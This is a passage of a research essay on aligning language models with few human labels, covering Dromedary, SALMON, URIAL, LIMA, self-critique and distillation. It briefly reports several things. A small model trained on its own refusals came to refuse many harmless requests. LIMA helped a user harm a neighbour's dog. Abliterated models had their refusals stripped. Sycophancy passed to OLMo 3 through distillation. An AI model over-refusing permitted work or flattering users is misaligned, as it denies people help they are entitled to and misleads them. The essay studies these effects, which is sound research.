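The two Dromedary papers also count supervision differently. In the first, Sun and colleagues count 77,000 annotations for InstructGPT. That figure matches the sum of InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations, 33,000 ranked prompts and 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts, so it includes prompts with no human answer or label. Counted the same way, Dromedary-2 used about 477,500 annotations (157,500 prompts and 320,000 preferences), plus its exemplars and principles.

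Counted in pairs, Dromedary-2 and InstructGPT used human preferences on a similar scale. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, or roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million in all. Dromedary-2 therefore didn't necessarily need six times as much human work.

Sun and colleagues could reply that their second paper counts only new annotations. Counting this way is fair when comparing Dromedary-2 with LLaMA-2-Chat, because Meta's total of 1,418,091 also includes only the preferences Meta collected itself. It excludes the public data, including Anthropic's, that Meta also used to train its reward models.

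But the paper doesn't apply this rule to every model. Its table lists 9,846 demonstrations for Guanaco, an open assistant from 2023, all from the existing OpenAssistant dataset. SALMON also reused public data for Dromedary-2, but the table doesn't count it.

Choosing when to stop training may also involve some supervision. Sun and colleagues usually got the best results after 100 to 200 steps of PPO, and finding the best point requires a measure of quality. If they used their chat benchmarks for this, GPT-4's judgments helped select the final model, even though GPT-4 labelled none of the training data.

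### What taught SALMON's reward model about harm

The reward model could have learned to recognise harm from Anthropic's labels, the Reddit votes, the synthetic comparisons or LLaMA-2's pretraining. Comparing its accuracy at different stages helps narrow down the possibilities.

Trained on human preferences alone, the reward model agreed with 70.3% of Anthropic's harmlessness labels. Adding the synthetic data raised this to only 71.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so human preferences alone produced about 96% of the final margin over chance.

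The Reddit votes probably contributed little to this compared with Anthropic's labels. Sun and colleagues also list results for SteamSHP-XL, a smaller reward model trained on SHP. It matched Anthropic's helpfulness labels 66.8% of the time but its harmlessness labels only 34.2% of the time, well below chance. This makes sense if Reddit users favor more forthcoming answers, which are often worse when the request is harmful. The comparison is indirect because SteamSHP-XL is a different kind of model.

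However, the 96% doesn't measure how much the human labels were needed. The reward model might have learned much of the same thing from the synthetic data if it had been trained on that first. The test also favours the human labels, because the test pairs come from the same Anthropic dataset as half of those labels. A reward model could score well by learning that dataset's particular standard of harmlessness, including its preference for evasive answers.

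One missing experiment would settle most of this. The table gives accuracy on the harmlessness pairs:

| | Without synthetic comparisons | With synthetic comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Without human preferences | Not reported | Not reported |
| With human preferences | 70.3% | 71.2% |

The important cell is the top right, which is for a reward model trained from LLaMA-2 on the synthetic comparisons alone. A score of nearly 70% would mean the human labels were useful but not necessary, while a score near the 54% that the fine-tuned model got when simply asked which answer was more harmless would mean SALMON's ability to judge harm came almost entirely from those labels.

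To test the finished assistant, the researchers could do a second run that applies PPO using the reward model from the bottom left, with no principles in its input. This would be ordinary RLHF on public data. Comparing the result with Dromedary-2 would show how much the principles and synthetic comparisons added, provided both runs used the same length bonus. Without these two runs, the results can't support Sun and colleagues' claim of "a definitive confirmation" that AI feedback can fully replace human feedback from scratch.

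### When the judge is stronger than the writer

Proprietary models can also supply hidden supervision through their judgments. Archit Sharma and colleagues studied this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). At the time, developers of open models often fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5, then applied reinforcement learning with preferences from GPT-4. The reinforcement learning usually helped, which seemed to show that AI feedback was valuable.

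Sharma and colleagues found that nearly all of this gain came from the difference between the two OpenAI models. When GPT-4 also wrote the fine-tuning answers, fine-tuning alone beat the existing two-stage pipelines. The preference stage had mainly been an indirect way of learning from GPT-4. They also found that the benefit of AI feedback varied a lot with the base model, the judge and the evaluation method, so it may still help in some cases.

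In Zhang's rebuild of Constitutional AI, Llama 3-8B learned first from its own revisions and then from GPT-4o's choices between responses. GPT-4o is a far stronger model, and Zhang reports the drop in attack success rate only for the whole procedure. This is a serious problem because either stage could have produced the drop. A useful control would be to have GPT-4o write safe answers to the same questions and fine-tune Llama on those. If that lowered the attack success rate as much, the constitution and the critiques would have added little.

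In Reflect-Reasoning, Bell and colleagues replaced the GPT judge with the original Tülu model, and most of the improvement from reinforcement learning remained. A stronger judge was therefore helpful but not essential there. This is only a partial control, because both versions had already learned from GPT-4.1's critiques and revisions.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem when training SIGMA, since the same Qwen model writes and judges. Their results still fit one part of Sharma and colleagues' argument, because reinforcement learning without a stronger judge gave no clear safety advantage over fine-tuning, the simpler method. The fine-tuned version did about as well as the reinforcement learning version on two of the four safety benchmarks and better on the other two.

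In SALMON, too, the model that wrote the answers judged them. The outside knowledge came from the human preferences in the reward model, which served much the same purpose as GPT-4 in the pipelines that Sharma and colleagues criticised.

### Assistant text in pretraining

Self-Align's claim to start "from scratch" depends on the base model having no earlier training as an assistant. This was a reasonable description of LLaMA in early 2023. Meta had finished collecting its training data before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the data can't include ChatGPT conversations. The same description is much harder to defend for a base model from 2025 or 2026.

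Some assistant text gets into pretraining data by accident, when web crawls pick up chatbot conversations that people have posted or instruction datasets and preference pairs that researchers have published. A model that learns to predict this text also learns how an assistant answers, refuses and apologises. When a developer later gives the model a list of principles and asks it to continue a conversation, it may draw on thousands of examples of other assistants following similar rules.

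Developers also add such text on purpose. In its Qwen3 technical report (2025), Alibaba describes using earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of tokens for pretraining, including question-and-answer text and instructions. Those earlier models had already been through assistant training. Ai2 included instruction data and reasoning traces in the mid-training of Olmo 3 (2025), partly to prepare the model for assistant training. Mid-training is a late phase of pretraining that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text.

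By 2026 researchers were also using mid-training for alignment. Zhang and colleagues cite two studies from that year in which researchers mid-trained models on documents that were derived from a model spec and explained the reasons for the desired behaviour. They describe the effects as extending beyond the situations in the training data. A model trained this way would have learned a set of principles before the stage usually called alignment.

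Using few exemplars and principles is weaker evidence of little supervision for a recent base model than it was for LLaMA. The same sixteen principles might work better on a new model because it is more capable, or because its pretraining data already contained answers written under similar rules. A developer with only the finished weights can't easily tell which.

A base model may behave well for reasons other than having read chatbot text, though. Before any alignment training, LLaMA-2-70B scored far higher than the first LLaMA on the harmlessness part of the HHH evaluation. According to the Dromedary-2 prompt, the model's knowledge ended in 2022, before ChatGPT. Better general ability might explain the improvement, or the pretraining data might have included Anthropic's preference dataset or the evaluation itself, since both were public by then.

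Researchers could test how much Self-Align depends on instruction data in the base model's training by using an open model such as Olmo, whose training data Ai2 publishes. They could repeat the mid-training without the instruction data, then apply Self-Align to both versions. If the principles worked equally well on each, the instruction data would matter little. This test would take far less compute than pretraining a new model.

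### The case for leaving reused data out

Supporters of these methods can reasonably answer most of this by pointing out that public data adds nothing to a research group's costs. Replacing SALMON's 320,000 human preferences would cost between $96,000 and $214,000 at the 2023 prices of about $0.30 to $0.67 per comparison, but Sun and colleagues downloaded them, and any other group could do the same. Zero new preference labels is therefore the correct figure for planning a budget.

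Prompts are also easier to get than labels. Writing a question takes less time than writing a good answer or carefully comparing two long answers, and users write questions anyway. A model can also generate prompts, as LLaMA did for the first Dromedary and Qwen did for SIGMA. Counting a prompt as equal to a demonstration, as the Self-Align paper did for InstructGPT, therefore seems unfair.

There is even an argument that the preference labels contain less than their number suggests. Suppose each labeler independently picks the better answer with probability $a$. Two labelers then agree with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$. InstructGPT's labelers agreed about 73% of the time, which gives $a\approx0.84$. If either answer is equally likely to be the better one, a label carries

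$$1+a\log_2 a+(1-a)\log_2(1-a)\approx 0.36\ \text{bits}$$

of information about which it is. At that rate, 320,000 labels carry about 14 kilobytes. Dromedary-2's 31 principles take up roughly 5 kilobytes of plain text. Anthropic's labelers and Reddit's voters may be more or less reliable than OpenAI's, and much of the text in a principle is redundant, so the comparison is only good to an order of magnitude. But it makes it plausible that a page or two of rules could replace a large set of labels, if the model understands the rules well enough to apply them.

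These arguments support the practical claim that a small group can align a model cheaply, but not the scientific claim that a model can be aligned from principles alone, because the model still learns from labels even when they are free. A group working in a language with no public preference data could translate SALMON's principles in an afternoon, but it would have no equivalent of the 320,000 comparisons in that language.

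Developers who reuse human labels also adopt the judgments behind them. For example, a model trained on Anthropic's older harmlessness labels learns some of the labelers' preference for evasive answers, even if the developer's written principles specify something else. SALMON's developers could edit a principle in a minute, but they would have had to retrain the reward model on different labels to change what it had learned from the human ones.

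## How capable the starting model must be

All these savings depend on a starting model that can already do much of the work. Both Dromedary models started from the largest LLaMA model of their day. A page of principles describes what developers want from a model but teaches it few new skills. Self-alignment therefore mostly makes a model do reliably what it already does some of the time.

### When a model can learn from itself

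Song and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a condition that researchers can measure. In their framework, a model $f$ writes answers, checks them, favours the ones it rates highly and then trains on the result. Let $u(x,y)$ be the true quality of answer $y$ to request $x$, from 0 to 1. The model's average quality is

$$J(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim f(y\mid x)}\big[u(x,y)\big]$$

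The check gives each answer a weight $w(x,y)$, such as 1 to keep it and 0 to discard it. The answers that remain follow a new distribution $f_w(y\mid x)\propto f(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)$. The generation-verification gap is the improvement that the check brings:

$$\text{gap}(f)=J(f_w)-J(f)$$

If the gap is positive, a model that learns to imitate the kept answers will improve by roughly that amount. Otherwise, training on them won't help.

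Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 60 are acceptable. The gap depends on which ones it keeps:

| Judge | Acceptable answers kept | Unacceptable answers kept | Acceptable share of those kept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 54 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 82% | +0.22 |
| Weak | 33 of 60 | 18 of 40 | 65% | +0.05 |
| Guessing | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 60% | 0 |
| Misled | 24 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 50% | −0.10 |

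The judge doesn't have to be right more often than the writer, though people often summarise the condition as judging better than writing. Suppose the model writes an acceptable answer 60% of the time and a weak judge is right only 55% of the time, about as often as SALMON's judge matched people on harm. The judge still helps a little, because it keeps good answers at a higher rate than bad ones.

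The formula also shows that the method can't help with a request if the model never writes a good answer to it, because then $f(y\mid x)=0$ for every good answer and no weight can change that. The same reasoning applies to Self-Align, which gets good answers mostly through the principles in the prompt rather than through a judge. LLaMA had to be able to write a good answer with the principles in its prompt before it could learn to write one without them.

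Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of models and found that the smallest models couldn't improve themselves. The absolute gap didn't rise consistently with pretraining compute, but the relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement, rose with its logarithm. The two measures differ because strong models have fewer mistakes left to remove. Going from 20% to 36% acceptable answers is a gain of 16 points and a relative gap of 0.2, whereas going from 90% to 95% is a gain of 5 points and a relative gap of 0.5.

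Some tasks didn't fit this pattern. Checking a factual answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, so the models had little to gain from checking. Most of the models couldn't reliably check a finished Sudoku grid, even though that is far easier than filling one in. Repeating the process stopped helping after two or three rounds.

A model that gets better at writing doesn't automatically get better at judging. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to solve problems did not make it better at checking its own solutions, but training it only to check made it better at solving. *Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) models the course of training by assuming that the gap between a model's ability to solve and its ability to verify drives improvement, which the paper describes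 as a conjecture.

### Rare abilities stay rare

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tested the limit directly on competition mathematics. They chose 22 problems that Qwen3-8B had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, then trained the model on either its own solutions or those of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, using the same training questions and amount of data. Three forms of self-training improved the model on 0 to 2 of the 22 problems, while training on the stronger model's solutions improved it on 8 to 11. On the ten problems that Qwen had never solved, the difference was too small to support a conclusion.

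Claims that a model has taught itself something new need careful checking, because a model can solve a problem by chance after failing it many times. Xu and colleagues ran the untrained model twice on the same competition problems. On the second run, it solved 7 of the 25 problems that it had failed to solve in its first 128 attempts, getting one lucky answer on each.

Alignment may be easier than this, since refusing to help a burglar is a common skill. The important question is how much of an assistant's behaviour a base model can already produce.

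### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" in *LIMA*. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use when interacting with users. They fine-tuned LLaMA-65B, which is also Dromedary's base model, on 1,000 examples. They took three quarters of these from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the others themselves.

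In a test with 300 prompts, people rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of Alpaca that Zhou and colleagues had trained from the same base model on 52,000 examples. LIMA's fine-tuning data included no conversations longer than one exchange, and 15 of its 42 replies in longer conversations failed. Adding 30 sample dialogues to that data cut failures to 1 in 46 replies. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model to converse, so LIMA had probably learned most of that ability in pretraining.

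The evidence is weaker for avoiding harm. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed a refusal. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, the model recommended an antihistamine and began explaining how to give it. It had more trouble when the malicious intent was implicit, where refusing takes some judgment as well as the right tone.

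The superficial alignment hypothesis also doesn't extend easily to reasoning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on either LIMA's examples or 1,000 examples of a specific task. The task examples gave much better results in mathematics and multi-step questions. They may still have drawn out an ability the model already had, but examples for reasoning have to show more than style.

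### Three examples and no training

If alignment mostly selects a style, a prompt might be enough to align a base model. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the chat version of Llama-2-7B write answers, then checked how the base model ranked each token. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Most of the rest were stylistic words such as "Hello" and "However", or words used to refuse and apologise.

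These percentages make the difference look smaller than it is. The base model was continuing the chat version's text, so its predictions already depended on how that answer began. A "cannot" near the start can turn instructions for a crime into a refusal, even if both models predict the same words from then on. Fu and colleagues saw the same pattern in reasoning models.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get this behaviour with a prompt alone. Their method, URIAL, gives a base model a general description of a good assistant and three worked examples, about 1,000 tokens in all. In one example, a user wants to torture a friend over stolen money, and the assistant sympathises, objects and suggests other ways to deal with the theft. OpenAI's models scored the answers to 1,000 requests on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety, using a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores.

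| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL | Official assistant version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

For the two stronger base models, URIAL beat the developers' own training. It also raised Llama-2-7B's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29, and to 4.97 with eight examples. This is good evidence that a base model can act as an assistant when its prompt includes examples of how to do so. However, the researchers modeled the layout of the examples on ChatGPT's style, and the judges were ChatGPT and GPT-4, which may well give higher scores to answers that resemble their own.

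### Where prompting falls short

The result looked less impressive on a standard test with more models. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran URIAL on the two-turn MT-Bench with models that included the base version of GPT-4.

| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, official assistant | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, official assistant |
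|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher in the first turn only for Llama-2-70B and the early Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested. In the second turn it scored lower for every model, usually by a lot. GPT-4's base model did worse in the second turn than Llama-2-70B, so a strong base model is not enough. The second-turn scores are low partly because URIAL's examples stop after one exchange. With two-turn examples, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

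The official assistants had also learned from far more data, so Zhao and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples. With good examples, the two were almost equal in the first turn, but fine-tuning was clearly better in the second. Adding more examples to the prompt stopped helping after 10 to 30. This supports training on the prompted answers, as in Self-Align, instead of leaving the prompt in place.

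Some of URIAL's success had nothing to do with its prompt. Lin and colleagues always took the most likely next token and penalised repetition. With those settings, a later version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 in the first turn without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

The most important result for principle-based methods is that URIAL's MT-Bench scores barely changed when Zhao and colleagues removed the written rules from its prompt and kept the examples. Removing Dromedary's principles while keeping its exemplars might also make little difference. But MT-Bench hardly tests how models handle harmful requests, where one would expect the rules to matter most.

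### Recognising harm in one's own answers

Methods that use critique need a model that can spot harm in its own writing. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Menke and Tan, 2025) tested this in four assistants of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models were abliterated, meaning their refusal behavior had been removed, so any caution would have to come from the critique. Without further training, each model answered 90 harmful requests, critiqued its answers and rewrote them.

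The two models built on Llama became much less harmful. The better one, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, removed all the harm in several categories. The other, Llama-3.1, often detected the harm but added a warning and left the harmful content in. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved little, mostly because they failed to detect the harm. Some of their critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer better.

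Menke and Tan also ran standard tests before and after the abliteration (scores in percent):

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-distilled Llama-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.3 → 68.1 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 72.3 → 71.2 | 74.2 → 70.6 |
| Is this action wrong? | 60.2 → 59.4 | 56.8 → 56.2 | 73.7 → 71.8 | 73.7 → 53.7 |
| Multiple choice on illegal activities | 86.0 → 83.8 | 77.8 → 77.4 | 88.6 → 81.3 | 89.8 → 82.1 |

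The model that corrected itself best scored lowest on nearly every other test. General knowledge and accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions are therefore poor guides to whether a model can critique itself. After abliteration, Qwen could still identify harmful situations in multiple-choice questions, but it almost always replied "no" when asked whether an action was wrong.

The experiment can't show that Llama models are better at self-critique in general, because abliteration damaged the other two models more. In their abstract for a 2025 ICLR workshop, Menke and Tan write that the other models "struggled with harm detection", but in the full text's abstract they mention only "less improvement". The results in the full text fit the stronger wording better.

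### Is self-improvement emergent?

Zhang concluded from Llama 3-8B's looping output that self-improvement, like reasoning and mathematical ability, is emergent, meaning that small models lack it and large ones have it. Showing this requires testing several sizes under the same conditions, but Zhang tested only one. The only comparison was with Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, which also differed in its data, training method and starting point. In addition, GPT-4o chose the preferred answers, so a failure in the second stage wouldn't have been purely a failure of self-improvement.

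Bai and colleagues asked models of several sizes to choose the better answer in each of 438 pairs, many of them about subtle harm. Larger models were more accurate, and the researchers expected from the trend that models with more than 52 billion parameters would rival reward models trained on human labels. This suggests that the ability to judge answers improves gradually with size rather than suddenly, though the experiment didn't test training.

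*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) reports the best controlled comparison since then. The Google team trained three sizes of Gemma 3 on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Each model judged its own solutions and was then trained with DPO on the resulting pairs. The team also trained each model with correct labels for comparison. The table covers one round of training, and its last column is calculated from the team's figures.

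| Model | Accuracy before | Best result from own judgments, one round | Result from correct labels, one round | Share of the gain from correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

The 1B model's small gain is probably noise, since three of the five settings made it worse. It often turned correct solutions into wrong ones when revising them. The 4B model improved a lot, and the 12B model did nearly as well as with correct labels. A second round on harder puzzles took the 4B model to 44.8% with its own judgments, but two rounds with correct labels took it to 53.3%, so the gap widened. Qi and colleagues call this a capability threshold and put it at a starting accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles.

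Zhang's idea is partly right, but the threshold depends on the task as much as on the model. On harder puzzles with six to eight people, the 4B model never got above about 21% using only its own judgments. Qi and colleagues also cite studies in which models of 1.5 or 3 billion parameters improved themselves, and they found no consensus on which sizes benefit most. An 8-billion-parameter model is well within the range where self-improvement can work, which makes it more likely that the training data caused the looping Zhang described.

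### What small models can do now

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to training from written principles. Qwen3 models wrote stories, and a frozen copy of the same model compared pairs of them by a written criterion, such as whether the plot has a clear structure. With a fixed list of criteria, the reward kept rising but the stories soon stopped improving. The researchers therefore started with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, always giving half of the weight to the newest.

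After this training, the 0.6B model wrote stories that beat those of its original version 54.6% of the time, which may be no real gain. The rate rose steadily with size, to 75.2% for the 14B model. However, Llama-3.2-3B reached 76.4%, so the model family seems to matter as much as the size. Three professional annotators preferred the trained 4B model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. The trained 4B model also won 40% of comparisons with the original 8B model, up from 12% before training.

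The method also raised the 4B model's score on health questions by 14.6%, but Motwani and colleagues took the 13 criteria for that training from the benchmark's own grading rubrics, so the training was similar to the test. All their models had also been trained as assistants before the experiment.

Small models can also learn to refuse from their own text, though Fu and colleagues' Qwen3-1.7B ended up refusing many harmless requests too. Small models can write refusals easily but have more trouble distinguishing which requests to refuse.

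Parameter counts also understate how much small models have changed since 2023. A common estimate of pretraining compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta trained LLaMA-65B on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about $5.5\times10^{23}$ operations. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens, which is about $8.6\times10^{23}$ operations for the 4B model. Song and colleagues found that pretraining compute predicts self-improvement, and by that measure the 4B model, which runs on a laptop, starts ahead of LLaMA-65B, the base model for Dromedary.

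## Why open-model developers chose distillation instead

In spring 2023, a small group with a LLaMA model could generate and filter hundreds of thousands of training answers with a 65-billion-parameter model, as Sun and colleagues did for Dromedary, or it could buy or collect answers from a stronger model. Most open-model developers used the stronger model's answers. Many still do in 2026, though the stronger model is now often open-weight.

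### What each route cost

Taori and colleagues paid just under one cent for each of Alpaca's 52,000 training pairs. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight A100 graphics processors and cost less than $100. The five student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with those of its teacher model, text-davinci-003, in a blind test. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

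Vicuna's training answers were free, because ChatGPT users had already posted them online. LMSYS put the cost of training at about $300 for the 13-billion-parameter version and $140 for the smaller one. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna-13B's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's.

The cost of Self-Align can be estimated from its size. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. In the second stage, LLaMA-65B handled 366,718 requests, each with about 1,800 tokens of principles and exemplars and up to 256 tokens of output. That comes to roughly

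$$366{,}718\times2{,}056\times2\times65\times10^{9}\approx9.8\times10^{19}$$

operations. An A100 that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 270 hours, which costs $1,100 at the $4 or so per hour that Alpaca's figures imply. Generating text usually uses the hardware much less efficiently than this, and the other stages add to the bill, so the whole run may have cost several thousand dollars. At Alpaca's price, the 258,878 answers that survived the filter would have cost about $2,500 from OpenAI.

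Effort explains more of the choice than price per answer does. Self-Align needed hardware that could run and train a 65-billion-parameter model, a carefully written prompt, a filter, and a fourth stage to fix answers that were too short. The resulting model still did worse than Vicuna-13B, a model one fifth its size, when GPT-4 was used to compare their answers.

### From ChatGPT to open-weight teachers

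Ready-made datasets soon made distillation even easier. UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, contains about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, written by a range of models and scored by GPT-4. Later that year, Hugging Face trained Zephyr-7B by fine-tuning the Mistral-7B base model on about 200,000 conversations written by ChatGPT, then applying DPO to preference pairs from UltraFeedback. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, almost the same as Dromedary-2's 7.37, with a tenth of the parameters. Part of that score may come from training on GPT-4's preferences, since GPT-4 also graded MT-Bench.

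Later open models used more teachers and gave them more specialised jobs:

| Student | Year | Teachers | What they supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Conversations from ChatGPT and scores from GPT-4 |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among others | Part of the fine-tuning data, plus preference labels from GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1's distilled models | 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | About 800,000 examples, mostly of reasoning |
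| OLMo 3 | 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 | Reasoning traces, preferred answers and preference labels |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to the White House | Not public |

By OLMo 3, most of the teachers were open-weight models from Chinese companies, and the datasets were far larger. Nathan Lambert, who worked on OLMo 3, wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that its fine-tuning set contained 20 billion tokens. He described distillation as a shortcut to more compute. A developer who buys a model's answers pays only for what it uses, while a large research cluster requires a lot of money up front. Using open-weight teachers brings back some of that cost, because someone has to run them. Ai2 relied on grants of computing time, including time on the Frontier supercomputer, to generate its synthetic data.

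### Other explanations

Developers chose distillation partly because small models were poor judges. LLaMA-7B couldn't reliably tell which of its own answers was better, so developers working at that size needed another judge, and GPT-4's labels were already available to download. But this doesn't explain why developers also trained their models on stronger models' answers. It also explains less each year. Some 4-billion-parameter models can now improve by judging themselves, yet OLMo 3's developers still used outside teachers for a 32-billion-parameter model.

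Leaderboards scored by GPT-4 gave developers another reason to imitate OpenAI's models. A model trained to copy ChatGPT's layout and tone was likely to score well with a closely related judge. However, human raters rewarded the same traits. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 and crowdworkers showed the same trends when comparing imitation models with ChatGPT, and that GPT-4 favoured ChatGPT slightly more than the crowdworkers did. Leaderboards scored by people would probably have encouraged imitation too.

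Meta's early licences mattered mainly because they made OpenAI's terms less of a deterrent. Taori and colleagues prohibited commercial use of Alpaca because of LLaMA's noncommercial licence, OpenAI's ban on developing competing models, and a lack of adequate safety measures. A developer who couldn't sell a LLaMA model anyway gave up little by accepting OpenAI's restriction too. But the LLaMA licence applied equally to Dromedary, so it gave developers no reason to prefer distillation to self-alignment. The LLaMA-2 licence, if anything, favoured self-alignment, because it prohibited using the model's outputs to improve other language models but made an exception for LLaMA-2 and its derivatives. Even after Mistral-7B was released under a permissive licence in September 2023, Hugging Face trained Zephyr on data from OpenAI's models.

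### What imitation copies

Gudibande and colleagues made the best-known case against distillation. They collected ChatGPT's answers from three public sources, including about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, without using OpenAI's service. They then fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this data. Crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

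The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%.

The imitation models' knowledge didn't improve. In one published example comparing two reinforcement learning algorithms, ChatGPT's answer is mostly right, while the imitation model's answer has the same structure and confidence but is completely wrong. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and ChatGPT scored 31.

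| LLaMA model | Before training | After broad imitation | After 6,000 targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

For the targeted version, ChatGPT wrote short factual questions and answers in the style of the test. Training on these closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the 7B model and nearly two thirds for the 13B model, whereas broad imitation widened the gap for both. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying a specific skill is far easier than copying a whole assistant, and that better base models would help open developers more than additional imitation data.

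The result from Gudibande and colleagues is a weaker objection to distillation for alignment than their paper's title suggests. Developers who align a base model mostly want to change how it responds, so that it answers the question, admits ignorance and refuses harmful requests. Imitation did this well. The trained models produced less toxic text because they had learned to decline as ChatGPT does. Gudibande and colleagues call imitation "highly effective" when a developer has a powerful base model and wants to avoid paying for annotation. Neither imitation nor self-alignment adds knowledge to the base model, so self-alignment has no advantage in that respect.

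Training a model on its own answers may make it more honest than distillation would. Gudibande and colleagues warn that training a model on answers that go beyond its knowledge can teach it to guess, and its own answers should carry less of this risk. The TruthfulQA results support this only partly, since Dromedary beat the rebuilt Alpaca but lost to Vicuna-13B.

### Reasoning traces carry more than style

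DeepSeek's distilled models were strong evidence against the claim that imitation copies only style. The company fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on R1's 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. For comparison, it also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with large-scale reinforcement learning. That model solved 47.0% of the problems on a 2024 mathematics competition, while the distilled model of the same size solved 72.6%. Xu and colleagues later found that, on rarely solved problems, Qwen3-8B also learned far more from a stronger model's solutions than from its own.

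A reasoning trace shows a student model the steps behind a result, which an ordinary answer omits. Anthropic measured how much those steps help, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026). A student trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, while a student trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%. That drop is large, but the second score shows that a student can still learn a lot from summaries.

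Gudibande and colleagues' findings did not rule out this outcome. They found that targeted imitation worked, and most of R1's examples targeted reasoning. The Qwen base models were also much stronger than LLaMA-13B. Gudibande and colleagues wrote that matching ChatGPT broadly would take imitation data closer to the scale of pretraining. That seemed impractical when their own largest set had 150 million tokens, but OLMo 3's fine-tuning set was more than 100 times as large. Their finding about factual knowledge still seems sound, since a trace that shows how to solve an equation won't supply many missing facts.

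A teacher model can give its student only limited help during reinforcement learning. Interconnects points out that the student has to generate its own attempts at this stage, which takes most of the compute, and another model's text can't replace them. The teacher can still grade the attempts.

### Inherited flaws and missing safeguards

A student model can pick up its teacher's faults as well as its style. Gudibande and colleagues list inherited weaknesses and biases among the drawbacks of imitation, and they expected the teacher's ability to be a rough upper limit on the student's. Sycophancy spread to OLMo 3 through training pairs in which it was almost invisible. The upper limit isn't strict, since delta learning can improve a model using answers worse than its own. Lambert also notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, partly, in his view, because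 Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

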